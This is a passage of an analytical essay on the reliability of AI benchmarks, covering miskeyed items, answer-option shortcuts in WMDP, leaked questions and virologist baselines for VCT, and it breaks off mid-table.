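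In that case the model's answer does reflect knowledge of physics. FutureHouse found a less reassuring example in Humanity's Last Exam. A question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert read the pharmacy standard as applying that limit to vials and requiring immediate use of ampoules. The question writer may have taken the answer from a misleading slide in a public presentation, and AI research tools that find the slide often give the same answer. A model that does the same gets credit for repeating the writer's error.

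Predicting mistakes is a poor reason to call a model dangerous, since a wrong answer about an experiment doesn't become helpful because a specialist also believed it. Rein thinks that predicting mistakes is a useful skill in its own right, and it is for a teacher or an editor. Matching wrong answers can also indicate that a model has seen the answer key. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found that one reward model, which scores other models' answers, agreed with suspected wrong labels in tests of such scoring 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. They say that it may have trained on data overlapping with the tests or been tuned too closely to them, and that it's impossible to tell which from its answers.

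### How response patterns flag an item

Researchers can look for wrong keys without understanding the questions, by checking whether stronger models do worse on an item than weaker ones. Suppose the key for the clarinet item gives E when the correct answer is C. Forty models answer this item and a second music item whose key is correct.

| Result on the second item | Chose C | Chose E | Chose another note |
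|---|---|---|---|
| 20 models answered correctly | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| 20 models answered incorrectly | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Success on one item goes with success on the other if the number of models that got both right, multiplied by the number that got both wrong, exceeds the number that got only the first right multiplied by the number that got only the second right. With the correct key, C, the difference is 17 × 15 − 3 × 5 = 240. With the wrong key, E, it is 2 × 14 − 18 × 6 = −80, so models that succeed on the second item tend to be marked wrong on the clarinet item.

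Truong and colleagues prove that such negative relationships shouldn't occur under the common assumption that a model's total score contains all the test's information about its ability. Under that assumption, more able models are more likely to answer each item correctly. Two quantities that both rise with ability cannot be negatively related across a group of models, apart from random error, so a clearly negative result means there is a problem with the item or the assumption.

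Their method has four steps:

1. Collect every model's right and wrong answers to every item.
2. For each pair of items, estimate a tetrachoric correlation, which treats each right or wrong answer as the visible result of an underlying continuous skill. It always has the same sign as the subtraction above.
3. Average each item's correlations with all the others.
4. Rank the items from lowest to highest and send the lowest 50 to human reviewers.

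They applied this method to nine benchmarks, not including GPQA, with between 40 and 91 models each. Two licensed medical professionals reviewed the medical questions and a Thai speaker reviewed a Thai exam, but for some general-knowledge questions the reviewers relied on public sources such as Wikipedia. On the benchmark where the method performed best, 42 of the 50 flagged questions had real flaws, a *precision* of 84%.

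Questions counted as "flawed" include some with problems other than a wrong key. In one GSM8K example, the marking software accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions and found about 30 invalid, of which 93% had marking problems and 3% had wrong keys. High precision therefore means that most of the questions the method flags have some flaw, but the flaw may not usually be a wrong key.

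Precision also doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. Three related statistics each found different ones, and none found them all. The method worked better with more models and with models from more companies. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, far more than the twelve models in FUSE.

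### The 2026 audit and GPQA Diamond

Land and Bikel used item response curves on a larger scale, with 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including Diamond. They added a fourth parameter, *d*, the success rate that a curve approaches as ability rises. On a sound item, *d* should be close to 1, because a sufficiently able model will almost always choose the key. It should be lower if the key is wrong, because able models will tend to choose another answer.

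They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which stronger models generally did better. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted two curves to each item, one with *d* set to 1 and one with *d* set to 0. For each curve they calculated the average log-likelihood per model, which measures how well it explains the answers, and subtracted:

Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1)

A positive Δℓ means that the models' answers fit better with the assumption that stronger models reject the key. This test flagged 874 of the 19,164 items left after removing ties and items that every model answered the same way. Of the 200 highest-ranked items, excluding those with more than one acceptable answer, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

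These percentages come from another AI model, GPT-5.4, which read strong models' arguments for and against each label and decided which side was right. Land and Bikel inspected the top flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes endorsed a label when the question had no single best answer. Δℓ rises when strong models disagree with the key, so a strong model is a lenient judge of whether the flagged labels are wrong. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking, but many models could still make the same mistake. The 95% is therefore weaker evidence than Truong and colleagues' 84%, which came from human reviewers.

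The method flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions that Land and Bikel included. A random choice of 874 items would have contained seven or eight Diamond questions, so Diamond looks no worse than the average of the other tests. Land and Bikel had no specialists to check the six flagged questions, and they counted all of Diamond's keys as correct when calculating precision.

The six flags differ greatly in strength, with Δℓ ranging from 0.004 to 0.136. Over 114 models, the largest value means that the models' answers are over five million times as likely if strong models reject the key as if they accept it. The smallest means they are only about 1.6 times as likely. Related models make similar mistakes, so the larger figure exaggerates the evidence. The two strongest flags are on questions of judgment about which specialists could reasonably disagree, such as which data problems most often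 cause hidden errors in genomics. Three of the others are on questions whose answers an expert could work out: a ratio of atoms in two stars, the symmetry of a molecule and the product of a reaction.

Six of 165 and the seven of 198 in *FindTheFlaws* are both about 3.6%, but one set of objections came from strong models and the other from human specialists, so the disputed questions may not be the same.

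### Sound items that look miskeyed

A difficult item with a correct key can produce the same pattern as a miskeyed one. Suppose the clarinet item's key, C, is correct. Weak models guess and are right 25% of the time. Most stronger models know the instrument transposes but apply the rule in the wrong direction, so they are right only 10% of the time. The rest are experts and are always right. If two of the 20 stronger models are experts, the group will give about 3.8 correct answers, fewer than the 5 expected from 20 weak models, and the item will look miskeyed. If five are experts, the group will give about 6.5, and the item will look correctly keyed.

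Land and Bikel think something like this explains Diamond's six flags, because GPQA's writers designed the wrong options to attract people with partial knowledge. They note that response data can't distinguish this case from a wrong label. Truong and colleagues identify another cause: an item may depend on a different skill from the rest of the test. If a test has a few laboratory questions among hundreds of textbook ones, and the models with the best textbook knowledge are worse at laboratory problems, the laboratory questions will have negative correlations.

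Removing every flagged item would therefore especially damage a test of rare expertise. It would discard questions that only an unusually capable model can answer, which are the most likely to distinguish a new model from its predecessors. It would also automatically raise the scores of current strong models, because their answers differ from the key on the discarded items. Land and Bikel describe their flags as "a review queue and not a relabeling", which seems the right way to use them.

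*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on statistics exams. The researchers checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model answered correctly against the original exam materials, and found two wrong keys. The other questions they checked were hard, needed an image, or referred to an earlier question that the models couldn't see. The review let the researchers distinguish these causes, which produced similarly low scores but called for different remedies.

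Reviewers can also repair a question or mark it uncertain, as Zhai and colleagues did with 689 questions. But a reviewer may lack the same expertise the models lack, and a specialist who knows which answer is the key may defer to it. A fairer procedure would show two specialists the competing answers and the arguments for each without identifying the key, and include some unflagged questions for comparison. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, having two specialists each spend an hour on each of the six flagged Diamond questions would cost about $1,200.

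### Disputed keys in VCT

Disputed answer keys are harder to settle in virology troubleshooting. SecureBio reported "a few consistent cases" in which AI models disagreed with the experts' answers for VCT, and said this had made it consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. It didn't report the number of cases or the outcome of any review, so outsiders can't estimate VCT's ceiling from its report.

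When models consistently disagree with an answer key, the key could be wrong. The models could also have learned the same mistake from published papers, or the key could record something virologists know from practice and rarely write down. The last possibility matters especially for VCT, which is meant to test such unwritten knowledge. SecureBio interprets the models' high scores as a sign that they are good at finding expert consensus. If so, their shared disagreement with a key is some evidence that the few virologists behind it departed from the wider view of the field, though that view can also be mistaken.

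Asking more virologists to vote on an answer key may not help much. Individual virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT, so a majority could easily reject a correct key. Asking about each statement separately would be more informative, because a select-all item is unreliable if even one of its statements is disputed. If 2% of statements have the wrong answer in the key, independently of one another, about 8% of four-statement items and 18% of ten-statement items will contain at least one error. A model that judged every statement correctly would get no credit for those items. If specialists still disagree about why a harmless experiment failed, someone could repeat it with each proposed correction to see which works.

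## Questions that can be answered without the knowledge

An item with a correct key still fails to test knowledge if its options give the answer away. To find such items, a *choice-only test* shows a model the answer options without the question. If the options hold no information about the key, the model will score about as well as random guessing.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives a harmless example. The options are used motor oil, a used soda can, used styrofoam plates and leftover medicine. A model that sees only these options might choose the can because it is the only one related to drinks, which takes no knowledge of the subject. Or it might notice that the other three are hard to recycle, infer that the question is about recycling, and use what it knows about recycling to answer. A choice-only score counts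 the answer as correct either way.

### The test on WMDP's biology items

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about hazardous biology from the training data of small language models, then used WMDP to check whether the models lacked that knowledge. To estimate how well a model could score on WMDP by test-taking skill alone, they gave three other models the answer options for all 1,273 biology items without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

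Memorised items probably do not explain the highest of these scores, because Llama 3.3's reported knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and WMDP came out in March 2024.

All three models were right on 405 items, or 31.8%. O'Brien and colleagues labelled these "shortcut" items and kept the other 868 as a reduced test. The table shows how their own 6.9-billion-parameter models did on each part when shown the questions.

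| Training data | All 1,273 items | 405 "shortcut" items | Other 868 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weaker biology filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Stronger biology filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

Removing the 405 items lowers the unfiltered model's score by almost ten points and reduces the apparent effect of the stronger filter from 12.9 points to 8.5.

Developers still report scores on the full set. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives results for four models on all 1,273 items, ranging from 78.1% to 86.4%. If the lowest and highest scorers both answered all 405 "shortcut" items correctly, they would have scored about 68% and 80% on the rest. The full set would then make both models look more knowledgeable, and the gap between them look smaller, than the reduced set would.

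### How many of the 405 were luck

Three models that guess independently among four options will all be right on one item in 64 on average, or about 20 of the 1,273. But language models learn from similar text and may share habits, such as preferring a certain option letter or wording. If all three always made the same guess, they would all be right on about a quarter of the items, or 318.

Neither figure is a fair estimate, because the models clearly weren't just guessing. The table instead assumes that some items contain a clue that all three models use, and that the models guess on the rest. It shows how many of the 405 they would then have answered correctly by luck, depending on how often their guesses coincide because of a shared habit.

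| Guesses that follow a shared habit | Items with a clue | Lucky items | Blind score this predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 391 | 14 | 48% |
| Half | 272 | 133 | 41% |
| All | 116 | 289 | 32% |

The models' actual blind scores averaged 52%, which fits the first row of the table best, so luck probably explains a small part of the 405. The calculation in the table is crude, though, because a real clue may help one language model and not another. Nobody can tell which of the 405 were due to luck.

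The 868 remaining items aren't free of clues either. Together, the three models gave about 1,988 correct blind answers. The 405 items account for 1,215 of those, which leaves about 773 on the others, an average accuracy of 29.7%. Guessing would give just under 24%, because the selection removed every item that all three guessed correctly. "Shortcut" and "robust" are reasonable names for two groups of items that differ on average, but they are weak evidence about any single item.

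Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used repeated trials to try to distinguish clues in the answer options from luck. He took 11,990 four-option items from an examination for judges in Ukraine, hid the questions, and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 each set of options in eight random orders. Independent guesses would be right all eight times on an average of 0.2 items. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419. This rules out lucky positions, but a model that always picked the same option regardless of order, for a reason unrelated to the correct answer, would also be right every time on about a quarter of the items. Haiku's overall score of 38.3% without the questions is stronger evidence of clues, because such choices would average out to 25% across a large set.

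### When a blind answer uses knowledge

The results for the filtered models suggest that many of the 405 "shortcut" items test knowledge of biology. If a model could answer them from superficial features such as answer length, removing biology text from its training data should make little difference. The stronger filter lowered accuracy on these items by 24 points, nearly three times the drop on the other 868. One plausible reason is that the options are often complete statements, only one of which is true, so a model that knows the field can pick it out without seeing the question. Another is that the shortcut items cover better-known facts, which the unfiltered model had more chance to learn.

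Accuracy on the "shortcut" items was still 49% after the stronger filter, well above chance, so some clues seem to work with little biology.

O'Brien and colleagues saw other signs that models can answer questions without the knowledge. They trained some models on deliberately falsified biology documents, expecting scores to fall, but the filtered models' scores often rose. They suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to use clues in the answer options. They also tampered with the filtered models' internal activations, tuning the change on 32 separate questions. This was surprisingly effective at raising multiple-choice scores but had no such effect when the models could not compare the options.

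Balepur and colleagues try to distinguish answering from clues in the options from answering by inferring the question. They ask three strong models to answer from the options alone and then guess the question. An item counts as having a shortcut if the models choose the correct answer but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the models answered 83% of items correctly without seeing the question, but only 6% met this stricter definition. The 6% figure may be too low because the models guess the question after choosing an answer. A correct guess shows that they could reconstruct the question, not that they used it to answer.

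Step-by-step reasoning seems to help models less when they can't see the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) compared twelve models with and without such reasoning, in 36 combinations of model and test. Reasoning raised accuracy in 27 combinations when the model saw the question and the answer options, and in 15 when it saw only the options.

In a test of hazardous knowledge, recognising a true statement about virology is some evidence of knowing virology. It is weaker evidence than answering the question without options, because a person who needs help in a laboratory will not have a list of four answers that includes the correct one.

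### What the clues look like

The simplest clue to the correct answer is length. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on WMDP's biology items, or about 586 correct answers. If length were unrelated to correctness, this rule would get about 318. Correct answers probably tend to be longer because question writers add qualifications until nobody can dispute them, and spend less effort on the wrong answers.

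Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, came across the same clue in WMDP's computer security items. They made a model forget certain facts, then retrained it on different facts from the same field to see whether the forgotten ones came back. Accuracy rose on 21 questions and did not rise on 7. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) and one of the 7 (14%). With so few questions, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 9% of the time.

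Sondej and Yang also gave the questions to Claude Opus 4.1 and asked what set the 21 apart, without hinting at an answer. It replied that their correct answers were often the most detailed or specific option and described what a program does, while the wrong options tended to be vague. In one case, the question names a setting in a program and the correct answer spells out that name in ordinary words. Similarly, a music question might ask what a clarinet's register key does and offer "It changes the register" as an option. A choice-only test can't detect this kind of clue, because it depends on seeing the question.

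The position of the correct answer can also be a clue, especially when a model writes the questions. *RippleBench* (2025) used a model to generate 352,961 questions on topics drawn from WMDP's biology questions. The correct answer is C in 44.1% of them and D in only 8.1%, so always answering C would beat random guessing by 19 percentage points unless the options were shuffled.

A model that favors one answer position can appear to know the content. In Ovcharov's study, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% blind, but it answered A on 92% of the items, and A was often the correct answer. He corrects for this by placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn and averaging the scores. A model that chooses by position alone then averages exactly 25%, because its probabilities of picking A, B, C and D add up to 1. Anything above that average comes from the content of the options.

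### Why a human filter can miss these clues

WMDP had no non-expert filter, so the clues in its questions don't show which clues such a filter would have let through. A filter removes a clue only to the extent that its non-experts use it. Suppose the longest option is correct in 46% of a set of four-option questions, and a question survives if at most one of three non-experts answers it correctly. If each non-expert picks the longest option 40% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, the longest option will be correct in 28% of the surviving questions, close to the 25% expected by chance. If they instead pick it 10% of the time, the figure falls only to 42%.

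People who filter questions probably rarely use clues such as the length of an option. Their task is to find the answer, often with a search engine and a bonus for success, so they study the question. They also see few items and usually don't learn which of their answers were right, so they can't easily discover that long options tend to be correct.

A model can learn these patterns from thousands of marked examples. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on items it had not seen. On MMLU-Pro, where random guessing scores 10%, the model scored 23% before this training and 41% after. The result shows how much information about the answer the options contain, but an ordinary model may not use that information when it can also read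 the question.

Some clues are visible only to people with a little expertise. One of the Ukrainian items asks what a child under 14 may do alone. The correct answer is that the child may perform "minor" everyday transactions, and a wrong option is "various" everyday transactions. Someone used to reading the civil code will recognise the legal phrase, but most outsiders won't. Ovcharov didn't test human readers, but a filter based on outsiders could not remove such an item.

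When a model does the filtering instead of people, other models may still be able to guess the answers to the questions that remain. Ovcharov dropped every item that Haiku answered correctly blind in at least five of eight attempts, which left 8,128 items. Haiku then scored 20.4% blind on those, below chance, but GPT-5.6, which had no part in the selection, scored 51.5%. Of eighteen models not used in the selection, four beat chance by eight points or more after the correction for position, and the other fourteen beat it by about three points at most. O'Brien and colleagues chose their 868 items using three models from 2024 and 2025, so a stronger model may well find clues that those three missed.

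### Other formats and better wrong options

Select-all items, such as those in VCT, make weak clues less useful but don't remove them. If a model could judge each statement correctly 70% of the time from the wording alone, with independent errors, it would get 24% of four-statement items and 3% of ten-statement items right. The first figure is slightly above the virologists' average of 22.1% on VCT. The 70% is hypothetical, not an estimate of how strong VCT's clues are, but the calculation shows why a blind run would be worth publishing for a select-all test with such a low expert baseline.

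Questions can also pass the choice-only test and still contain clues to the answer. Ovcharov ran the test on LEXam, a set of law examination questions whose options are combinations such as "i and iii", and found that scores were at chance when only the options were shown. The test hides the question, which contains the statements those numerals refer to. If the true statements tend to be longer, a model that sees the whole item can still use their length to guess the answer.

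Chandak and colleagues remove the options, giving a model only the question, and have a second model check its answer against the key. To test this, they measured how well several marking methods agreed with known correct marks on a set of mathematics problems, using a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit to a model that could not produce the answer without the options. Checking free answers against the key scored 0.97, even with a very small model as the checker. On GPQA Diamond, recent models used as checkers agreed with human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another.

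Asking for open answers does not correct wrong answer keys, and it works only if the question is specific enough to have one recognisable answer, which many multiple-choice questions are not. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 of WMDP's 1,273 biology items when they built a version in which a model never sees the options together, because those items included phrases such as "all of the above" or asked which option was the most extreme. Their version measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length. The filtered models scored at about chance on it, although they had scored around 34% on the reduced multiple-choice set.

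Writing better wrong options is difficult. MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU questions from four options to ten, using a model to write the added wrong options. Chandak and colleagues' trained model scored 39% blind on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%, so the added options made the correct answers easier to pick out. On SuperGPQA, an expansion of GPQA written with help from models, their model scored 34% blind, where chance is 10%. They note that GPQA's writers took explicit measures against such clues.

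Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with a second correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro. One question asks how much an atomic number changes. The keyed answer is "zero", but the model had added "does not change" as a wrong option. Ovcharov's rewritten options looked so plausible that blind accuracy fell to 16.8%, and a test-taker who knew this could score higher by avoiding the most plausible-looking option.

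### Leaked and memorised items

A model can also answer a question without the knowledge if the question was in its training data. "Google-proof" means that non-experts could not find the answer on the web as it was when they searched. Once somebody posts the question with its answer, a search may return both, and a model trained on that page may reproduce the answer. The human filter results for that question then no longer reflect what is available online.

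In the uplift study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices questions from eight test sets, using code names for the sets to make cheating harder. A few participants still found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and from LAB-Bench, a set on practical biology research, posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting answers on Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find very few of its questions, and asked them not to look at the answers. Most of these participants earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat, but the researchers were still trusting them to comply.

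Balepur and colleagues searched online for up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve tests and estimated that 45% of MMLU questions and 6% of SuperGPQA questions appear there. Their search missed many copies that human checkers found, so the true shares are probably higher. Ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the others. Memorisation could explain the gap, but widely copied questions may also cover more familiar facts. On questions from the SAT, an American school examination, models did slightly worse on those found online. Removing the questions found online from all twelve tests lowered each model's score by at most 1.4 points and left the ranking unchanged, so the effect matters mainly for a model close to a fixed threshold.

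### What private sets gain and lose

Keeping test items private makes them harder to find or memorise, and keeps hazardous ones from attackers. It also helps protect the integrity of an experiment. The members of Zhang's team who collected data from participants had no access to the answer keys, except those of Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, which were already public.

However, keeping a test private does not remove clues from its questions, and it makes them harder for outsiders to find. O'Brien and colleagues could measure the clues in WMDP because its questions are public, and outsiders found wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam for the same reason. A private test may have just as many faults, but readers cannot check for them and have to rely on the test-maker's word.

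*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* suggests compromises: holding back part of a set, giving access only to verified researchers, or publishing items after a fixed delay. It also argues that publication can reduce memorisation because developers can remove known test items from their training data, though this only works if they do. A delay suits a chemistry quiz better than a virology test, because a hazardous question may be no safer in two years. Verified access seems better for the virology test.

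The maker of a private test could also publish useful results without revealing any questions. It would take little effort to report how several current models score when they see only the answer choices, with the correct answer rotated through every position, and what score comes from always choosing the longest option. For a select-all test, the equivalent would be how often a statement's length or wording predicts whether it is true.

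## Comparing models with human experts

Developers judge a model's VCT score by comparing it with human virologists' scores, so the conditions the virologists worked under matter as much as the questions.

### How SecureBio measured virologists

SecureBio asked each virologist to name their areas of expertise and gave them only questions from those areas. According to Zhang and colleagues, whose team included several SecureBio researchers, the virologists had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use the web and any other resource except AI models and colleagues. Their average score was 22.1%.

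Giving virologists only questions in their own specialities probably raises the human score, since most would do worse on the whole test, but forbidding them to consult colleagues lowers it. The SecureBio virologist who announced VCT recalls, as a PhD student, showing pictures of failed experiments to several colleagues, some of whom had worked on variations of a single technique for up to twenty years. The baseline measures what one virologist can do alone with a search engine, which is less than a laboratory can do together.

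In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full set of 322 questions. The virologists' 22.1% came from a different mix of questions, so SecureBio also compared each virologist with the models on the questions that virologist answered. The table shows both results for five models.

| Model | Score on all of VCT | Virologists it outscored on their own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% |
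| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 (pre-release version) | 52.0% | All |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (pre-release version) | About 54% | All |

The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. OpenAI gave a limited group access to that model on 26 June 2026, a month before the second version of VCT came out, so its score belongs with the older scores. Anthropic reports an even higher score, 59%, for Claude Opus 5. Models that anyone can download score nearly as high. On the text-only part of the second version, where experts scored 21.1%, the *Beam Model Technical Report* reports 56.4% for GLM-5.2 and 52% for Beam.

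The right-hand column may not rank virologists by knowledge, because luck could produce much the same numbers. Suppose every virologist answers ten questions and has a 22% chance of getting each one right. About 84% of them will then score below 37.6%, and 95% will score below 43.8%, close to the 81% and 94% in the table. This calculation treats each model's score as constant across question sets, and the figure of ten questions is an assumption. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that 6% of virologists know more virology than o3. A model that beats every virologist is more impressive, because each of them had a chance to beat it by luck. GPT-5.5 came close to this on World-Class Biology, another SecureBio test. SecureBio reports that it outscored every specialist except one, who had answered only two questions in their own field.

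Refusals cause a similar problem for models. Claude Opus 4 refused to answer more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on human pathogens and did better than GPT-5.5 on the rest. A model's score on the few questions it answered can't fairly be compared with an expert average on other questions.

### Why virologists average 22%

This is partly because SecureBio wanted difficult questions. It describes them as the problems that virologists think a person is most likely to fail at without experienced guidance.

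The difficulty of virology can explain only part of the experts' low scores on VCT. SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test has the same select-all format but covers methods that a panel of experts considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory. Zhang and colleagues report that experts answering questions in their own areas scored 32.5% on it. If specialists miss two thirds of the questions about routine methods, the difficulty of virology may explain the ten-point gap between the two tests, but something else must explain most of the gap between expert scores and 100%.

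The all-or-nothing scoring is the most likely explanation for the low score. With seven statements per question and independent errors, a virologist would have to judge 81% of statements correctly to score 22.1%, so that score does not indicate a poor virologist.

The rule widens the models' lead, but it applies to them too, so it can't by itself explain why they do better. The format may also suit models for a reason unrelated to virology. A person who has worked out the main cause of a failed experiment may only glance at the remaining statements.

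Experts can also score low on tests without the select-all format. World-Class Biology asks for free-form answers, which markers check against lists of required and forbidden content. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, SecureBio says experts score under 15% on it, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. But SecureBio built the test around knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so a low average was to be expected.

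SecureBio could measure how much strict scoring lowered the virologists' scores with data it probably already holds. Zhang and colleagues also marked select-all answers by counting how many statements a person would have to add or remove to match the key. The same count for the virologists would show whether their wrong answers were usually off by one statement or by several.

Matching questions to the virologists' areas of expertise does not fully rule out narrow specialisation as the reason for their low scores, because they chose those areas themselves. Someone who lists cell culture may never have grown the kind of cell in the question. A simple check would be to ask each virologist, before they answer, how often they have done the procedure. Scores that rise steeply with experience would mean the baseline is low because the matching was too coarse, but if people who do the procedure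 every week still score about 22%, specialisation is not the reason.

### The consensus explanation

SecureBio's explanation is that the answer keys record a consensus among a few virologists, which individual experts often miss and leading models are good at finding. It suggests that models have learned the views of many specialists from papers, forums and patents, so their answers benefit from "the wisdom of the crowd".

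This explanation fits the results, but a model could also get them by reasoning well about experiments or by having read more than any person can. SecureBio could test the explanation by checking whether a group of experts does far better than its members do individually, as it should if each knows different parts of a consensus.

Suppose five new virologists judge every statement separately, and the majority decides. If each has an 81% chance of being right on any statement, independently of the others, the majority will be right on about 95% of statements. With seven statements per question, the group would score about 68%, higher than any model above. A real group would score lower, because virologists share some mistakes. But a score of 50% or more would be good evidence that the consensus exists and that individual virologists miss parts of it.

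If the group instead stayed near 22%, SecureBio's explanation would be doubtful, because models could hardly be reaching the keyed answers by averaging the field's views. Either most virologists would disagree with the answer keys, or the keys would reflect the opinions of whoever wrote and reviewed them.

The vote would not show whether models know anything beyond the consensus. Testing that requires questions on which accepted opinion is wrong. Suppose most virologists expect a harmless experiment to fail for one reason, and a careful trial shows that it fails for another. A model that has learned the consensus will give the accepted reason. VCT can't detect the error, because it gives credit for that answer.

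Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group until 2026, recommends testing whether models can predict the results of original experiments, so that "nature itself can serve as the adjudicator". He accepts that this approach can't be used to judge a new theory or a choice of research direction, whose value may not become clear for years.

He also writes that the scientists his group studied carefully tended to overestimate both their own abilities and how much they agree on topics that seem uncontroversial. He gives no figures. If he is right, this supports SecureBio's explanation in one respect, since it would be normal for an individual to miss the consensus. It is also a reason to trust the answer keys less, because three virologists who agree with one another may wrongly assume that everyone else does.

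### Novices who did not filter the questions

One way to check a test is to give it to groups whose scores should differ, which psychologists call a *known-groups comparison*. If virologists did no better on VCT than people with no scientific training, it would not be a credible test of virology.

Zhang and colleagues provide such a comparison. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered questions from several biology tests, alternating between tasks where they could use AI models and tasks where they had only the web. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is a SecureBio test in the same format, about laboratory work with especially worrying pathogens. The figures below are the group's average scores without AI, next to the experts' averages.

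| | Novices with web access | Experts with web access |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| HPCT | 10.4% | 31.0% |

The experts scored more than four times as high as the novices on VCT and three times as high on HPCT. The ten novices had no part in choosing the questions, so regression to the mean can't explain their low scores. Their scores give better evidence than the filter does that people without training can't answer most VCT questions by searching the web.

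The comparison is weaker evidence of whether the filter was necessary, because Zhang's novices saw only questions that SecureBio had kept. A philosophy graduate might have failed nearly all the discarded questions too, especially under a rule that gives no credit for six correct statements out of seven. SecureBio would have to give new people a mix of kept and discarded questions to find out what the filter contributed.

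It is also unclear how much the novices knew. If each question had seven statements, a score of 5.1% would correspond to judging 65% of statements correctly, well above the 50% expected from random guessing. If each had four, 5.1% would be slightly below the score expected from guessing. Their 10.4% on HPCT is better than guessing even with four statements per question, so they did find some relevant information.

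A gap between virologists and people who studied English could come as much from general scientific education as from virology. Biochemists with no experience of viruses would be a more informative comparison group. If they scored 18% on VCT, most of what it measures would be general laboratory sense. Zhang and colleagues recruited 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds, but gave them the long coding tasks, not VCT. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with some technical training, and comparing virologists with people who studied English doesn't show how that group would do.

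Ten novices are enough to show that experts score much higher, but too few to estimate precisely how much higher. If the novices' scores had a standard deviation of 7 points, the 95% margin of error on their average would be about 5 points either way, so the true average could be anywhere from almost zero to 10%. That whole range is clearly below the experts' score, but it is too wide to support a statement like "experts are four times as good".

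The two groups also had different time limits. Experts had up to half an hour per question, while Zhang's team gave novices up to 13 hours on the most complex tasks. The novices without AI gave their best guess at regular intervals, and their accuracy changed little over time, so a different limit would probably not have closed the gap. Stronger motivation might have narrowed it, since most of these novices earned the same whatever they answered.

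Even the meaning of the experts' 31.0% on HPCT is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues present it alongside the novices' mean, but according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, SecureBio describes 31% as a score above the experts' median. The mean and median could differ by several points if a few experts did very well on small sets of questions.

### Questions that are harder for people than for models

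An expert baseline is a fair comparison only if people and models of equal ability find the questions about equally difficult.

Where they don't, an item shows *differential item functioning* and needs a separate item response curve for each group *g*:

*P*<sub>g</sub>(θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*<sub>g</sub>(θ − *b*<sub>g</sub>)))

If *a* and *b* are the same for both groups, the item works the same for both. If only *b* differs, the item is harder for one group by the same amount at every ability, which psychometricians call a *uniform* difference. If *a* differs, the size of the gap depends on ability, and its direction can too.

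The question about a clarinet factory's serial numbers may be easier for a model than for a musician, because the model may have read the catalogue and almost no musician has. Suppose the question's discrimination *a* is 1, its difficulty *b* is 2 for people and −1 for models, and nobody can get it right by guessing. A person with an ability of 0 then has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a model with the same ability has a 73% chance.

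In practice nobody knows the abilities in advance. The *Mantel-Haenszel check* gets round this by comparing people and models with similar scores on the rest of the test. The analyst proceeds as follows:

1. Sort the test-takers into bands by their score on the other items.
2. In each band, multiply the number of models that were right by the number of people who were wrong, and divide by the size of the band.
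3. Do the same with the models that were wrong and the people who were right.
4. Add up the results of step 2 over all bands, and divide by the sum of the results of step 3.

The result is an odds ratio. A value near 1 means the item is about equally hard for matched people and models, and a value above 1 means it is easier for the models.

The table applies the check to two invented items, one about transposing for the B-flat clarinet and one about the serial number. There are 60 people and 60 models, and more models than people are high scorers.

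| | Transposition: people right | Transposition: models right | Serial number: people right | Serial number: models right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
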